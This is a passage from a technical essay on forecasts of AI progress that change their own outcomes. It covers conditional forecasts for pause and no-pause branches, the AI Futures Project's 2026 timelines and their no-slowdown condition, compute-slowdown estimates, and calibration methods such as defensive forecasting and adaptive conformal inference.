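All these calculations assume that the response affects the outcome before the target date. If recipients need 18 months to change the trend, their response can't make a one-year forecast wrong, however strongly they react. Boeken and colleagues mention Covid-19 forecasters who chose short horizons so that new public health measures would have little effect on the outcome. An AI forecaster can do the same, but a forecast that looks only a few months ahead is of little use to someone planning a data centre or drafting a law.

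A response that starts partway through the year has only part of its full-year effect. If k would be −0.5 over a full year but recipients begin to hold back only after six months, the effective value is about −0.25. Fybish and Susnjak note that the effects of a feedback loop may become visible only after people have used a model for some time. A forecaster who sees no reaction after three months might therefore wrongly conclude that k is zero, and publish another alarming forecast just as the response to the first one begins.

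The table sorts the cases for the one-year forecast, with values in doublings on the example's scale.

| Sign | Size | Smoothness | Timing | Average outcome if 7 is published | Self-consistent forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | Any | Either | Same rule and same surprise in all fitted years | 7 | 7 |
| Either | Any | Either | After the target date | 7 | 7 |
| Restraint | k = −0.5 | Smooth | From mid-year | 6.75 | 6.8 |
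| Restraint | k = −0.5 | Smooth | All year | 6.5 | 6.67 |
| Restraint | k = −1.5 | Smooth | All year | 5.5 | 6.4, but full revision diverges |
| Restraint | Pause costs 1.5 | Chance rises steadily | Within the year | 5.5 | 6.25, with a wider interval |
| Restraint | Pause costs 1.5 | Sudden, above 6.5 | Within the year | 5.5 | None |
| Racing | k = +0.5 | Smooth | All year | 7.5 | 8 |
| Racing | k = +1 | Smooth | All year | 8 | None, unless something limits growth |
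| Racing | Race adds 1 | Sudden, above 7.5 | Within the year | 7 | Both 7 and 8 |

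## Forecasting separately for each thing readers might do

If a regulator pauses AI development whenever a forecast exceeds a fixed threshold, the forecaster has no single correct number to publish. A conditional forecast avoids this problem by giving a separate distribution for each course of action. In the running example, the forecaster publishes an average of 7 (128 hours) if nobody pauses development and 5.5 (45 hours) if the regulator does. A regulator with a threshold of 6.5 sees that the average without a pause exceeds it, and orders a pause. The average outcome is then 5.5, as forecast for a pause.

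Conditional forecasts are also more useful to officials. Sarma and colleagues recommend building AI forecasts around conditional questions, because decision-makers have made little use of forecasts that don't show how their choices would change the outcome. They point out that knowing an event has a 20% chance does little to help an official judge whether a particular policy would raise or lower that chance. In the running example, the time horizon after one year has a 35% chance of exceeding 167 hours without a pause and a 3% chance with one. If the chance of a pause is 50%, the overall chance is 19%, and a regulator who sees only that figure cannot tell how much a pause would matter.

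*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, branches into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. They finished one ending and then wrote a more hopeful alternative that starts from roughly the same premises. Both endings are stories that show what each course might look like, without giving probabilities for dates. The group's later forecasts do give dates and probabilities, but only for a world in which nobody slows AI down.

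### The forecast of November 2026

In their forecast of 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues considered two kinds of AI. The first is a *Superhuman AI Researcher*, which a company would choose, even with no humans working alongside it, over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The second is a *Top-Expert-Dominating AI*, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. All six forecasters thought the first would probably arrive in 2027. They gave the second a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, a range that probably reflects differences among them.

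This was a large change. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest reason for the revision.

The authors compared several methods. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste along a straight line gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI carries out gave late 2027, and extending employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. The AI Futures Model gave the earliest median, February 2027, after they kept only the simulated histories in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance. The February date therefore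 depends on unusual simulated histories and deserves less weight than the agreement among the simpler methods. The authors also warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, though they doubted any would overturn the main conclusions.

Forecasters also condition when they keep only the histories that match a measurement, but that measurement is of something that has already happened. Conditioning on a slowdown means making an assumption about decisions that readers of the forecast haven't made yet.

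The words "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown" appear in the forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher but not in the next sentence, which gives the 35 to 65% range. The assumption very probably covers that range too, because the group behind the forecast had announced in August that all its forecasts would from then on assume that only technical limits held AI back. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a slowdown that rules out such AI before 2028. If the published range assumes no slowdown, the overall chance is 28 to 52%. If the range already allows for a slowdown, the chance without one is 44 to 81%.

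Unstated conditions can also make forecasters seem to disagree. Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and presented this as a disagreement with the AI Futures Project. He attached no condition to the number, though he noted that these dates would move later if laboratories or governments slowed development. A forecaster who gives 55% assuming no slowdown, and a 15% chance to a slowdown that would prevent the arrival, would give about 47% overall. The two forecasts could therefore rest on the same view of the technology.

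### What each condition excludes

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the group's August forecast (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), used different wording, making its dates conditional on AI development going "as fast as is technically feasible". The forecasters admitted that they had not previously been clear about whether they were predicting when AI would actually arrive or when it would arrive if only technology held it back. Their supporting documents implied that they had allowed for other kinds of slowdown, but some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed there would be none. A date may therefore have changed between an earlier forecast and the August one partly because the question changed.

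The condition also changes what very late dates mean. The August forecast concerned an *Automated Coder*, an AI that the leading AI company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030. Halstead gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after January 2050, and Lifland a 10% chance after October 2070. Because the condition excludes regulation, those last two dates reflect doubts about the technology and the model, and any chance of a political slowdown would push them later.

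The table compares how the two conditions apply to some possible events.

| Event | "As fast as is technically feasible" | "No substantial deliberate slowdown" |
|---|---|---|
| A law halts large training runs for a year | Excluded | Excluded |
| A laboratory delays one training run by six weeks for security | Excluded on a strict reading | Probably allowed |
| Investors lose confidence and cut funding | Probably excluded | Allowed |
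| An earthquake closes a chip factory | Allowed | Allowed |
| A government pays for a crash programme | Required on a literal reading | Allowed |

The condition surely wasn't meant to assume a crash programme, since the example given of what it excludes is government intervention to slow AI down. But on a strict reading, Anthropic's six-week delay would already have broken the August condition, so no later event could prove the forecast wrong. The November wording is easier to test because it allows small delays, although nobody has said how long a delay must be to count as substantial.

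The November paper also forecasts a world without a slowdown while arguing that it is incredibly urgent to pause or substantially slow frontier AI development, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If laboratories and governments follow that advice, nobody will find out whether the forecast was right.

### When readers' reactions leave a branch forecast unchanged

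The theory of conditional forecasts needs three symbols: F for the published forecast, A for the action that recipients take and Y for the outcome. Boeken and colleagues write a conditional forecast as

F(Y | A) = {F(Y | A = a) : a is a possible action}

They call the target *forecast-invariant* if

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A)

Here do(F) means that the forecaster publishes F. The equation means that once we know the action, the outcome doesn't depend on which forecast was published. This is true if the forecast affects the outcome only by changing the action, and if nothing else affects both the action and the outcome. In the running example, publishing 7 and 5.5 may cause a pause, but after a pause the average outcome is 5.5 whatever the forecaster published.

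A forecaster usually has some idea of what influences what, but not of how strong each influence is. Boeken and colleagues represent this knowledge as a diagram, G, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Their existence theorem says that the following statements are equivalent:

- For every causal model M that fits G, a correct forecast of Y given A exists.
- For every such model, P_M(Y | A, do(F)) = P_M(Y | A).
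- A separates F from Y in G, written Y ⊥ F | A.

*Separates* means that, once we know A, no path through the diagram connects the forecast to the outcome.

If the action separates the forecast from the outcome, P(Y | A) is the same whatever the forecaster publishes, so the forecaster can publish it and be correct. To prove the other direction, Boeken and colleagues assume that the forecast can influence the outcome along a path that bypasses the action, and construct a world in which every forecast is wrong. They take two different distributions, P₀ and P₁. If the forecaster publishes P₁ for at least one action, the outcome follows P₀, and otherwise it follows P₁. A forecast that includes P₁ is therefore wrong for any action it assigns P₁ to, and a forecast that omits P₁ is wrong for every action.

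Such a world is extreme, and the theorem shows only that a correct forecast might not exist without separation. If readers respond smoothly and weakly along the other path, each action may still have a correct forecast, but to find it the forecaster must calculate how readers will respond.

Boeken and colleagues also distinguish between a forecast's correctness for actions that can follow it and its correctness for actions that cannot. If publishing 7 and 5.5 always leads to a pause, later data can show whether the 5.5 was right but will never test the 7, which is the forecast the regulator acted on.

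Boeken and colleagues' example of a conditional forecast is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's temperature projections, one for each scenario of future air pollution. Publishing the projections may persuade people to pollute less, but it doesn't affect the atmosphere in any other way. AI progress consists largely of the work and spending of people who read the forecasts, so it is much harder to find an action that captures the whole effect of publishing one. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice.

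### Evidence that drives both pauses and progress

Early test results at a laboratory can show that AI is improving unusually fast. These results may alarm the regulator into ordering a pause, and they also mean that progress would have been fast in any case. The test results then drive both the action and the outcome, which breaks the assumption.

In the running example, suppose that the yearly shock is +1 or −1 with equal probability, which keeps its standard deviation at 1, and that laboratories' tests show early in the year which it will be. Without a pause, the horizon reaches 8 if the shock is positive and 6 if it is negative. A pause always removes 1.5 doublings, which lowers these values to 6.5 and 4.5.

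After a reassuring forecast, the regulator pauses development only if the tests look alarming. The outcome is then 6.5 doublings with a pause and 6 without one. Someone comparing the two would conclude that pauses speed AI up by half a doubling, although each pause slows it by 1.5. After an alarming forecast, the regulator pauses development whatever the tests show, and the average outcome is 5.5. The correct forecast for "a pause" is therefore 6.5 or 5.5, depending on which forecast was published.

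This also makes the AI Futures Project's condition ambiguous. If nobody slows AI down in 2027, one likely reason is that AI gave people less cause for alarm, perhaps because it improved more slowly than the forecasters expected. A forecast for the worlds in which no slowdown happens would therefore give later dates than a forecast for a world in which something prevented any slowdown. The project seems to mean the second, since its condition includes the words "as fast as is technically feasible". A government that wants to know what a pause would change also needs the second.

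A forecaster can fix the problem by publishing a separate forecast for each combination of evidence and action. In the example, the forecasts without a pause are 8 if the tests are alarming and 6 if they are reassuring. With a pause, they are 6.5 and 4.5. These four numbers are correct whatever the forecaster published before. The fix requires knowing which evidence influences regulators and being able to observe it. When the evidence is confidential, as most of what METR saw at Anthropic is, outsiders may not be able to tell which of the four cases they are in.

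### Responses outside the named action

Forecasts can also affect progress through people who play no part in the decision to pause. Suppose the regulator does nothing, but investors read the forecast of 7 and fund more research. If they had planned for 6 and their response coefficient is +0.2, the average outcome without a pause rises by 0.2 to 7.2. The self-consistent forecast for that branch is 7.25.

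A forecaster could include investors' actions among the conditions, but the number of branches grows quickly. Four kinds of recipient that can each speed up, slow down or carry on as before produce 81 combinations. Few readers would study that many distributions, and there would be too little data to estimate most of them. A better approach is to give separate branches to the few actions that could change the outcome by about as much as the yearly shock, and to treat the remaining response inside each branch as a source of error. In this example, ignoring investors adds an error of 0.2 doublings, compared with 1.5 for ignoring the pause.

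### Defining a pause

"A pause" can refer to many policies, and a more alarming forecast may lead to a stricter one. In the running example, halting all frontier development for six months loses 1.5 doublings. A three-month halt would give an average of 6.25 doublings, and a nine-month halt would give 4.75. If a mildly worrying forecast leads to a three-month halt and a very worrying one leads to a nine-month halt, the average outcome given "a pause" still depends on what the forecaster published.

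The forecaster has to define each action precisely enough that two readers would agree on whether it had happened. For a pause, the definition should specify which developers stop, what they stop doing, when and for how long, and who checks. "Regulators intervene" is too vague. "No developer starts a training run above 10^27 operations between 1 January and 30 June, and an outside inspector confirms it" is much better, though labs could still run small experiments and use their existing models for research.

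Laboratories might keep buying chips and designing methods during a six-month pause, then make up some of the lost progress when it ends. Forecasters predicting progress for a date two years away should state whether they assume such a catch-up.

Branches also shouldn't overlap, and if the forecaster plans to combine them, they should cover every possibility. The two branches in the example leave out a race, so a forecaster who thinks one is possible needs to add a third branch or widen the no-pause branch to include it. A final branch for everything else keeps the set useful if an unexpected policy is adopted.

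### A branch with slower growth in compute

Whitfill and colleagues estimate outcomes for one important kind of branch, in which laboratories' computing power grows more slowly. The action in these branches is a path of compute spending rather than a yes-or-no choice. Users of their web application can enter any path and see the time horizons the model implies.

The model ties algorithmic progress to the growth of experimental compute. To see how closely, call algorithmic efficiency S and experimental compute E. Whitfill and colleagues assume that

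growth rate of S ∝ E^λ / S^β

The exponent λ measures how much extra experimental compute helps, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. The growth rate can stay constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. This requires λ times the growth rate of E to equal β times the growth rate of S, so S grows λ/β times as fast as E. If training compute and experimental compute both grow at the same rate as total research compute, then

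horizon growth = γ(1 + λ/β) × growth in research compute

Here γ is the elasticity, which Whitfill and colleagues estimate at about 0.454 from the Llama and Qwen models. At that value, ten times the training compute with the same methods lengthens the horizon about 2.8-fold. They don't need γ and λ/β separately for their main forecast, because the product γ(1 + λ/β) equals past horizon growth divided by past compute growth.

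They estimate that ratio from OpenAI's models and spending between 2018 and 2025, when compute and the time horizon grew at nearly the same rate. The spending data come from tax filings and Epoch AI. To convert dollars into operations, the researchers had to guess which chips OpenAI used, what it paid for them and how fully it used them. They then took OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030, which the press reported in 2025. In that projection, compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. The table shows how much this slowdown delays various milestones compared with simply extending the trend.

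| Task length | Success rate | Elasticity | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 50% | Constant | 2 years |
| One week | 50% | Falling as compute grows | 7 years |
| One month | 50% | Constant | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One month | 80% | Constant | 7 years |

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress towards them happens after it begins. Suppose the growth rate falls to a fraction r of its former value, and a milestone would otherwise have arrived D years after the slowdown began. It now takes D/r years, so the delay is D(1/r − 1). If the growth rate halves, the delay equals D. A six-month halt, by contrast, delays every later milestone by six months.

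The delay in the second row is longer because that version of the model allows for the flatter slope among the largest Llama and Qwen models. Whitfill and colleagues therefore regard their main estimates as a lower bound on the delay if returns to compute are falling.

The study's main weakness as a guide to slowdowns is that OpenAI's compute never slowed during the period. When two quantities grow steadily, the ratio of their growth rates is constant whether or not one causes the other. The prediction that halving compute growth would halve horizon growth therefore comes from the study's assumptions about research. The tests on Llama and Qwen support the assumed link between training compute and the horizon, but not the link between experiments and better methods.

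METR's findings at Anthropic also cast doubt on the assumption that research cannot speed up without more compute for experiments. The calendar dates are outdated too, because they start from a trend that doubled every seven months. The estimated delays are more useful than the dates, but they are too long if AI is already making research less dependent on compute.

A forecaster can still use the proportional rule to build a branch. In the running example, halving the growth of research compute for one year cuts the drift from 3 doublings to 1.5, so the average outcome is 5.5. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that horizon growth at OpenAI would fall by about 45% rather than 50% if the number of researchers kept growing as before. With that figure, the average is 5.65.

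| Policy for the year | Average outcome | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 7 | 128 |
| Leading laboratory halts for six months, with a rival two weeks behind | 6.88 | 118 |
| Research compute grows half as fast, staff growth unchanged | 5.65 | 50 |
| Research compute and staff both grow half as fast | 5.5 | 45 |
| Every developer halts for six months | 5.5 | 45 |

The two policies at the bottom have the same effect after one year but can differ later, so a policymaker who saw only the one-year forecasts would think they were equivalent. The average wait for the 167-hour milestone is 13.5 months without a pause, 19.5 months with a six-month halt, and 27 months if growth is permanently halved.

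### Combining the branches

A reader who needs a single distribution can weight each branch by its probability. Such a combination is called a *mixture*. If p is the probability of a pause and each branch has a standard deviation of 1, then

mean = 7 − 1.5p

variance = 1 + 1.5² × p(1 − p)

At even odds of a pause, the mean is 6.25, or 76 hours. The variance is 1 + 0.5625, so the standard deviation is 1.25. The 1 comes from the yearly shocks, and the 0.5625 comes from not knowing whether there will be a pause.

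The mixture can mislead a reader who sees only its summary. Its average lies midway between the averages of the two branches. Those are only 1.5 standard deviations apart, so the mixture has a single peak, and a graph of it doesn't show that one decision accounts for more than a third of the variance. The forecaster should therefore publish the branches alongside the mixture.

Weighting the branches also brings back the problem that conditional forecasting was meant to avoid, because publication can change the probability of a pause. Suppose supporters of a pause campaign harder when forecasters consider it unlikely, so that publishing a probability q makes the true probability 0.8 − 0.6q. If the forecaster publishes 0%, the true probability is 80%. If the forecaster then publishes 80%, supporters relax and it falls to 32%. Only a forecast of 50% remains correct after publication, because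 it solves q = 0.8 − 0.6q. In this example, publication changes only the weights, and the forecasts of 7 and 5.5 remain correct.

A forecaster can avoid the difficulty by publishing the branches without assigning them probabilities. This suits a regulator deciding whether to order the pause, since the probability of a pause depends on the regulator's own choice. An investor deciding whether to pay for a data centre doesn't control that choice and needs some estimate of how likely a pause is.

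### Whether conditional dates mislead

Critics of conditional timelines argue that regulation could be the most important influence on when advanced AI arrives. Advanced chips come from a few very expensive factories, which governments can find and control, and governments have tightly restricted other powerful technologies, including nuclear power and human cloning. If regulation delayed AI by twenty years, a forecast that assumed no slowdown would have left out the main reason for the arrival date. Competition between countries makes such a long delay less likely, but still possible.

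Defenders can reply that a plainly stated condition is honest. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that the AI Futures Project adopted one because it thought such a forecast would be more informative than an attempt to estimate the chances of various degrees of slowdown. There is a good case for this division of labour, since people who know how to model AI research may have no special skill in predicting legislation. Combining the two judgements would also make it hard to tell which was responsible when the forecast failed.

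The reply is convincing only if the number is given with its condition, and in November it often wasn't. The forecast's subtitle read "Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", with no mention of a slowdown. Mowshowitz quotes Lifland's announcement, which also gave the new median of 2027 without the condition. Readers who saw only the subtitle or the announcement got an unconditional prediction, although the full text forecasts what will happen if nobody intervenes.

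Forecasters can state each forecast's condition in the title and next to every number, and estimate, even roughly, how likely that condition is to hold. A date that assumes no slowdown means something different to an investor if the chance of a slowdown is 5% than if it is 60%.

### Central banks' assumed interest rates

Central banks have a similar problem with inflation. They set interest rates partly based on an inflation forecast, and those rates then change inflation. Many deal with this by forecasting inflation under an assumed path for interest rates. The Bank of England, for example, has for many years published forecasts that assume rates will follow the path financial markets expect, alongside others that assume rates will stay constant.

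The constant-rate assumption is easy to understand but can be implausible. If inflation would rise far above the target at today's interest rate, everyone expects the bank to raise the rate. Exchange rates and long-term borrowing costs already reflect that expectation, so a forecast that uses them while assuming a constant rate relies on incompatible assumptions. AI forecasters can make the same mistake. If investors have already reduced their data-centre plans because they expect regulation, a forecast of AI progress that uses those plans while assuming no regulation will be too low.

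The bank avoids much of this inconsistency by assuming that interest rates will follow the path markets expect. The assumption also lets it send investors a signal. If the forecast shows inflation settling below the target on that path, investors can infer that the bank will probably keep rates lower than they had expected. The bank doesn't expect rates to follow the path exactly, and the forecast is useful because it shows what would go wrong if they did. The AI Futures Project uses its forecast in the same way, publishing dates for a world without a slowdown in order to argue for a slowdown.

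Some central banks go further and publish the interest rates they expect to set, as the Reserve Bank of New Zealand has done since 1997 and Norway's Norges Bank since 2005. They can do this because they control the interest rate that their inflation forecasts assume. A regulator with power over training runs could similarly announce the limits it planned to impose and forecast AI progress under them, whereas an outside forecaster can only guess the limits.

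## Forecasts that allow for or adapt to their own effect

Many readers want one number instead of a set of branches, and an outside forecaster cannot control how they respond to it. The forecaster can estimate the response and include it in the published figure. Alternatively, the forecaster can choose a forecast period too short for a response to affect the outcome, or correct for past errors without identifying their causes. METR, the AI Futures Project, and Whitfill and colleagues have not included an estimate of their readers' response in their published forecasts.

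Most of these methods come from machine learning and were designed for models that make separate predictions about many individuals. A hospital using such a model can collect thousands of outcomes in a year. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner contrast these predictions with a macroeconomic forecast, which is one central number that can move the whole economy. A forecast of the AI frontier is closer to the macroeconomic kind, and someone who publishes one every quarter has only 12 outcomes after three years.

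### Refitting after each outcome

The simplest way to allow for a response is the repeated revision described earlier, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call *repeated risk minimization*. The forecaster doesn't need to know k, but the convergence theorem assumes access to the whole distribution of outcomes after each publication. An AI forecaster sees only one outcome, which includes that year's shock. To follow the running example over several years, suppose recipients always plan for growth of 2 doublings a year, and publishing a growth rate of g leads to average growth of 3 + k(g − 2). With k = −0.5, the self-consistent rate is 2.67. If the forecaster always publishes last year's growth as next year's forecast, every shock carries over into the next forecast. The forecasts then scatter around 2.67 with a standard deviation of 1.15 doublings, and their errors have a standard deviation of 2,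 twice that of the yearly shock.

Smaller adjustments work much better. If the forecaster corrects the forecast by only a fifth of each error, the forecasts scatter by 0.28 doublings and the errors have a standard deviation of 1.08. Smaller adjustments also work under stronger restraint. The average distance from the self-consistent rate changes by a factor of 1 − (1 − k)/5 each year, so the forecasts settle for any k between −9 and 1. With full refits, they settle only for k between −1 and 1.

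Small steps correct errors slowly. With k = −0.5, removing 90% of an initial error takes seven years, and recipients may have changed their behaviour by then. Small steps also don't help if laboratories race so hard that k is 1 or more.

### Why a few forecasts cannot reveal k

A forecaster who can't wait seven years might estimate k and calculate the self-consistent rate, which is 2 + 1/(1 − k). Suppose the true k is −0.5, the forecaster knows how fast AI would progress without a response, and each of four yearly forecasts has exceeded recipients' plans by one doubling. The estimate of k then has a standard error of 0.5, so its 95% interval runs from −1.48 to +0.48, and after four years the forecaster still doesn't know whether publication slows AI down or speeds it up. Over that interval, forecasts of the time horizon after one year run from 85 to 243 hours.

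In reality, the forecaster doesn't know the drift either. The forecaster can then separate k from the drift only if the forecasts vary, and careful forecasts don't vary much. If they scatter by 0.28 doublings, as with the small steps above, the standard error of k is still about 1 after 12 years.

Publishing every quarter wouldn't help the forecaster learn k faster, because four quarterly outcomes give no more information about k than one yearly outcome. Each quarter contains a quarter of the yearly response but half of the yearly shock, since the standard deviation of a random walk grows with the square root of time. The forecaster could learn faster by publishing numbers that alternate each year between one doubling too high and one doubling too low, which would reduce the standard error to 0.25 after 16 years. But this would mean knowingly publishing wrong forecasts, and readers who found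 out would stop reacting to them, which would change k.

### Using the delay

In *Performative Time-Series Forecasting*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) track behaviour that changes before the outcome does, rather than estimating a response coefficient. In their main example, a forecast of many Covid-19 deaths leads people to travel less, and deaths fall some weeks later. A model that uses only today's travel data will miss the fall, because the later deaths depend on travel that hasn't happened yet.

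Their method has three steps:

1. Slide the travel series along the death series and find the delay at which the two match most closely. A strong opposite movement counts as a match too.
2. Train a neural network to predict travel that far ahead from past travel.
3. Give the predicted travel to an ordinary forecasting model, together with data that don't react to forecasts, such as people's ages.

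They tested the method on weekly Covid-19 deaths in the United States, up to eight weeks ahead, and on METR-LA, a road-traffic dataset unrelated to the evaluator METR. Across five types of forecasting model, errors were on average 37.1% lower for Covid-19 and 12.8% lower for traffic than with ordinary training. In a second test, the researchers retrained the Covid-19 models every week from October 2021 to March 2022 and made new traffic forecasts every hour. Errors fell by 16.3% for Covid-19 and 18.9% for traffic. In January 2022, when the Omicron wave was about to peak, models using the method predicted the fall in deaths with less delay.

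These gains are useful, but they don't show that forecasts changed anything, because the model doesn't include published forecasts. People may have stayed at home because of a forecast, the news or a sick neighbour, and the method treats all three alike. For traffic, the behaviour series is the volume at nearby sensors, and a jam spreads along a road whether or not drivers have seen a prediction. The tests therefore show the value of a good leading indicator, but they cannot show what would have happened if the forecaster had published a different number.

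An AI forecaster could apply the same idea to chip orders, data-centre construction or the starting dates of large training runs. These would show a response once it had begun, even if its cause was unknown. However, Zhao and colleagues assume that the delay they find in the training data stays constant. They estimated it from long weekly and five-minute series, while the AI industry has been through only a few cycles of building data centres and training models in them.

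### Forecasting less far ahead

A forecaster can also choose a period too short for any response to matter, as Covid-19 forecasters did. The US Covid-19 Forecast Hub collected predictions from many research teams every week, mostly for one to four weeks ahead. People who die of Covid-19 usually caught it weeks earlier, so new restrictions could barely change the number of deaths in the next two weeks. The teams didn't need to model how governments would respond to their forecasts, because each week's data already reflected the responses to earlier ones.

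In the running example, the three-month forecast is 4.75, or 27 hours, with an 80% interval from 17 to 42 hours. Suppose a forecast from last year is now causing restraint that lowers growth by half a doubling a year. Over one quarter, this removes 0.125 doublings and reduces the interval's coverage only from 80% to 79%. The restraint also no longer depends on the number the forecaster is about to publish, so the forecaster can subtract its effect, like that of a power shortage, without looking for a self-consistent forecast.

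The method assumes that even the fastest response takes longer than the forecast period. This is reasonable for data centres and training runs, which take months, but not for release dates, because a laboratory can read a forecast and withhold a finished model the same week. A quarterly forecast is therefore unlikely to affect how good the best existing model is that quarter, but it could affect how good the best released model is.

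Noise is a bigger obstacle for AI forecasts than it was for Covid-19 forecasts. The time horizon is expected to grow by 0.75 doublings in a quarter, but METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon spanned 2.1 doublings. So a quarterly forecast can look right or wrong because of measurement error alone.

Frequent revisions also do not turn short forecasts into a long one. A forecaster who makes a good forecast each quarter has four after a year, but an investor who needed a one-year forecast at the start had only the first, which covered one quarter. The AI Futures Project revises its forecast dates several times a year, but those dates are often more than a year away, which leaves readers plenty of time to change the outcome.

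### Correcting errors whatever their cause

A forecaster can also aim for a good record whatever recipients do, without modelling their response. The usual standard is calibration, which means, for example, that events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time.

A forecaster can be calibrated in the long run even when hostile recipients control the outcome, if it draws each published number at random and they have to act before seeing the draw. Foster and Vohra showed this in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), which, according to Perdomo and Recht's *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025), began an influential line of work on calibration as a repeated game against an opponent who chooses the outcomes. If the recipients know the number before they act, they can cause the event whenever the published chance is 50% or less and prevent it whenever the chance is higher, which makes every forecast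 wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

Vovk, Takemura and Shafer's *Defensive forecasting* (2005) introduced a simpler strategy, in which the forecaster chooses each forecast to offset past errors. Perdomo and Recht explain it with a yes-or-no event. Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, let p be the published probability, and let S be the running total of y − p. After the next outcome, the square of the total is

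(S + y − p)² = S² + 2S(y − p) + (y − p)²

If S is positive, the forecaster publishes p = 1, so y − p cannot be positive. If S is zero or negative, the forecaster publishes p = 0, so y − p cannot be negative. Either way the middle term is zero or less, and S² grows by at most 1 with each forecast. After T forecasts, S is at most √T in size, so the average forecast differs from the average outcome by at most 1/√T.

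This rule does even better. If it starts at 0, it always repeats the last outcome, and the gap is at most 1/T. After 12 forecasts, the average forecast is within 0.083 of the average outcome, although every forecast was either 0% or 100% and none used any knowledge of the subject. Perdomo and Recht use the example to show that such guarantees come from bookkeeping and require no insight into the future.

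A fuller version corrects the record near each probability separately. For every candidate p, the forecaster adds up past errors and gives more weight to occasions when the published number was close to p:

S(p) = Σ K(p, pₛ)(yₛ − pₛ)

Here pₛ and yₛ are the past forecasts and outcomes, and the weight K changes gradually with p. The forecaster publishes 1 if S(1) is zero or more, and 0 if S(0) is zero or less. Otherwise S(p) is zero for some p in between, and the forecaster publishes that p. With this choice, (y − p)S(p) is never positive, whatever the outcome y, and the average calibration error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

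In the running example, the time horizon has a 35% chance of exceeding 167 hours after one year without a pause and a 3% chance with one. Suppose the regulator orders a pause whenever the published chance is above 20%, so no single probability is correct. If the same situation recurred many times, a forecaster using defensive forecasting would find the threshold without being told it, by raising forecasts after those below 20% proved too low and lowering them after those above 20% proved too high. Eventually about 47% of forecasts would lie just above 20% and the rest just below, and the time horizon would exceed 167 hours 20% of the time, as forecast.

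### What recipients may see

A public forecast has to remain valid after everyone has read it, so it matters what each guarantee allows recipients to know before they act. The guarantee for the weighted version of defensive forecasting holds even when recipients see the exact published number, because the method treats 19.9% and 20.1% as almost the same forecast. The regulator makes each number badly wrong on its own, but the errors cancel when the forecaster evaluates the two together.

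Calibration at each exact value is harder, but Perdomo and Recht achieve it by rounding at random. On a scale of tens, for example, a forecast of 62% would become 60% four times in five and 70% otherwise. The guarantee holds even if recipients know these odds, but it fails if they act on the rounded number. Labs and regulators respond to the number they read, so this method doesn't suit published AI forecasts.

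Perdomo's 2025 method finds stable forecasts even when recipients see the forecast and respond to it abruptly. The forecaster runs an online method such as defensive forecasting for n rounds, stores the rule used in each round, and then picks one of the stored rules at random for every new case. Earlier methods generally needed the response to be smooth, but this one needs only bounded outcomes and recipients who keep responding in the same way. Its running time is close to that of ordinary machine learning.

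It also needs far more data than AI forecasters have. The simplest test is whether the average forecast matches the average outcome. For n forecasts, Perdomo's bound on the gap between the two is about 7.9/√n at 95% confidence. Both averages lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is informative only once it falls below 1. That takes 63 forecasts, or almost 16 years of one forecast per quarter. A bound of 0.1 would take about 6,300 forecasts.

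### Combining models that assume different responses

One method in Perdomo and Recht's survey gives a useful guarantee after only 12 forecasts. Suppose the forecaster has three models: the baseline, one that assumes restraint, and one that assumes a race. Every quarter, each model gives a probability for an event such as the record time horizon rising by more than one doubling. The forecaster gives more weight to models that have done better than the published forecasts, then chooses the next probability to publish so that, whatever happens, a combined measure of how far the forecaster has fallen behind the models can't rise.

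With N models and T forecasts, the average squared error of the published forecasts exceeds that of the best model by at most

ln(N)/(2T)

For three models and 12 forecasts, this is 0.046. Always forecasting 50% gives a squared error of 0.25, so the guarantee is strong enough to matter. It holds even if the forecaster doesn't know in advance which model is best, and even if recipients see the forecasts and act on them.

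The models can also use the forecaster's own published number as an input. Vovk calls such models "second-guessing" experts. The restraint model, for example, could give the event a 40% chance if the forecaster publishes 20%, but only a 30% chance if the forecaster publishes 50%. The forecaster could run several such models with different values of k against each other instead of estimating k first. The models' probabilities should change smoothly with the published number, because otherwise the search for a forecast may find no solution.

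The guarantee compares the models only on outcomes that followed the forecaster's actual publications. If publishing the restraint model's number would have calmed a race and made progress easier to predict, the comparison does not count that benefit, because nobody published that number. The result is also only as good as the best of the three models, and all of them could miss a new kind of response.

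### Adjusting the width of the range

In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, Gibbs and Candès (2021) apply error correction to ranges. They start from *conformal inference*, which turns any forecast into a range using past errors. For a 20% miss rate, the range is just wide enough to have contained 80% of past errors. This works if future errors resemble past ones, but they may not once recipients start responding to forecasts.

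The adaptive method replaces the fixed 20% with a working miss rate, a, that the forecaster updates after each outcome:

next a = a + step × (target miss rate − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 otherwise. With a target of 20% and a step of 0.05, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.04, which widens the next range, and a hit raises it by 0.01, which narrows it. One miss for every four hits leaves the rate unchanged.

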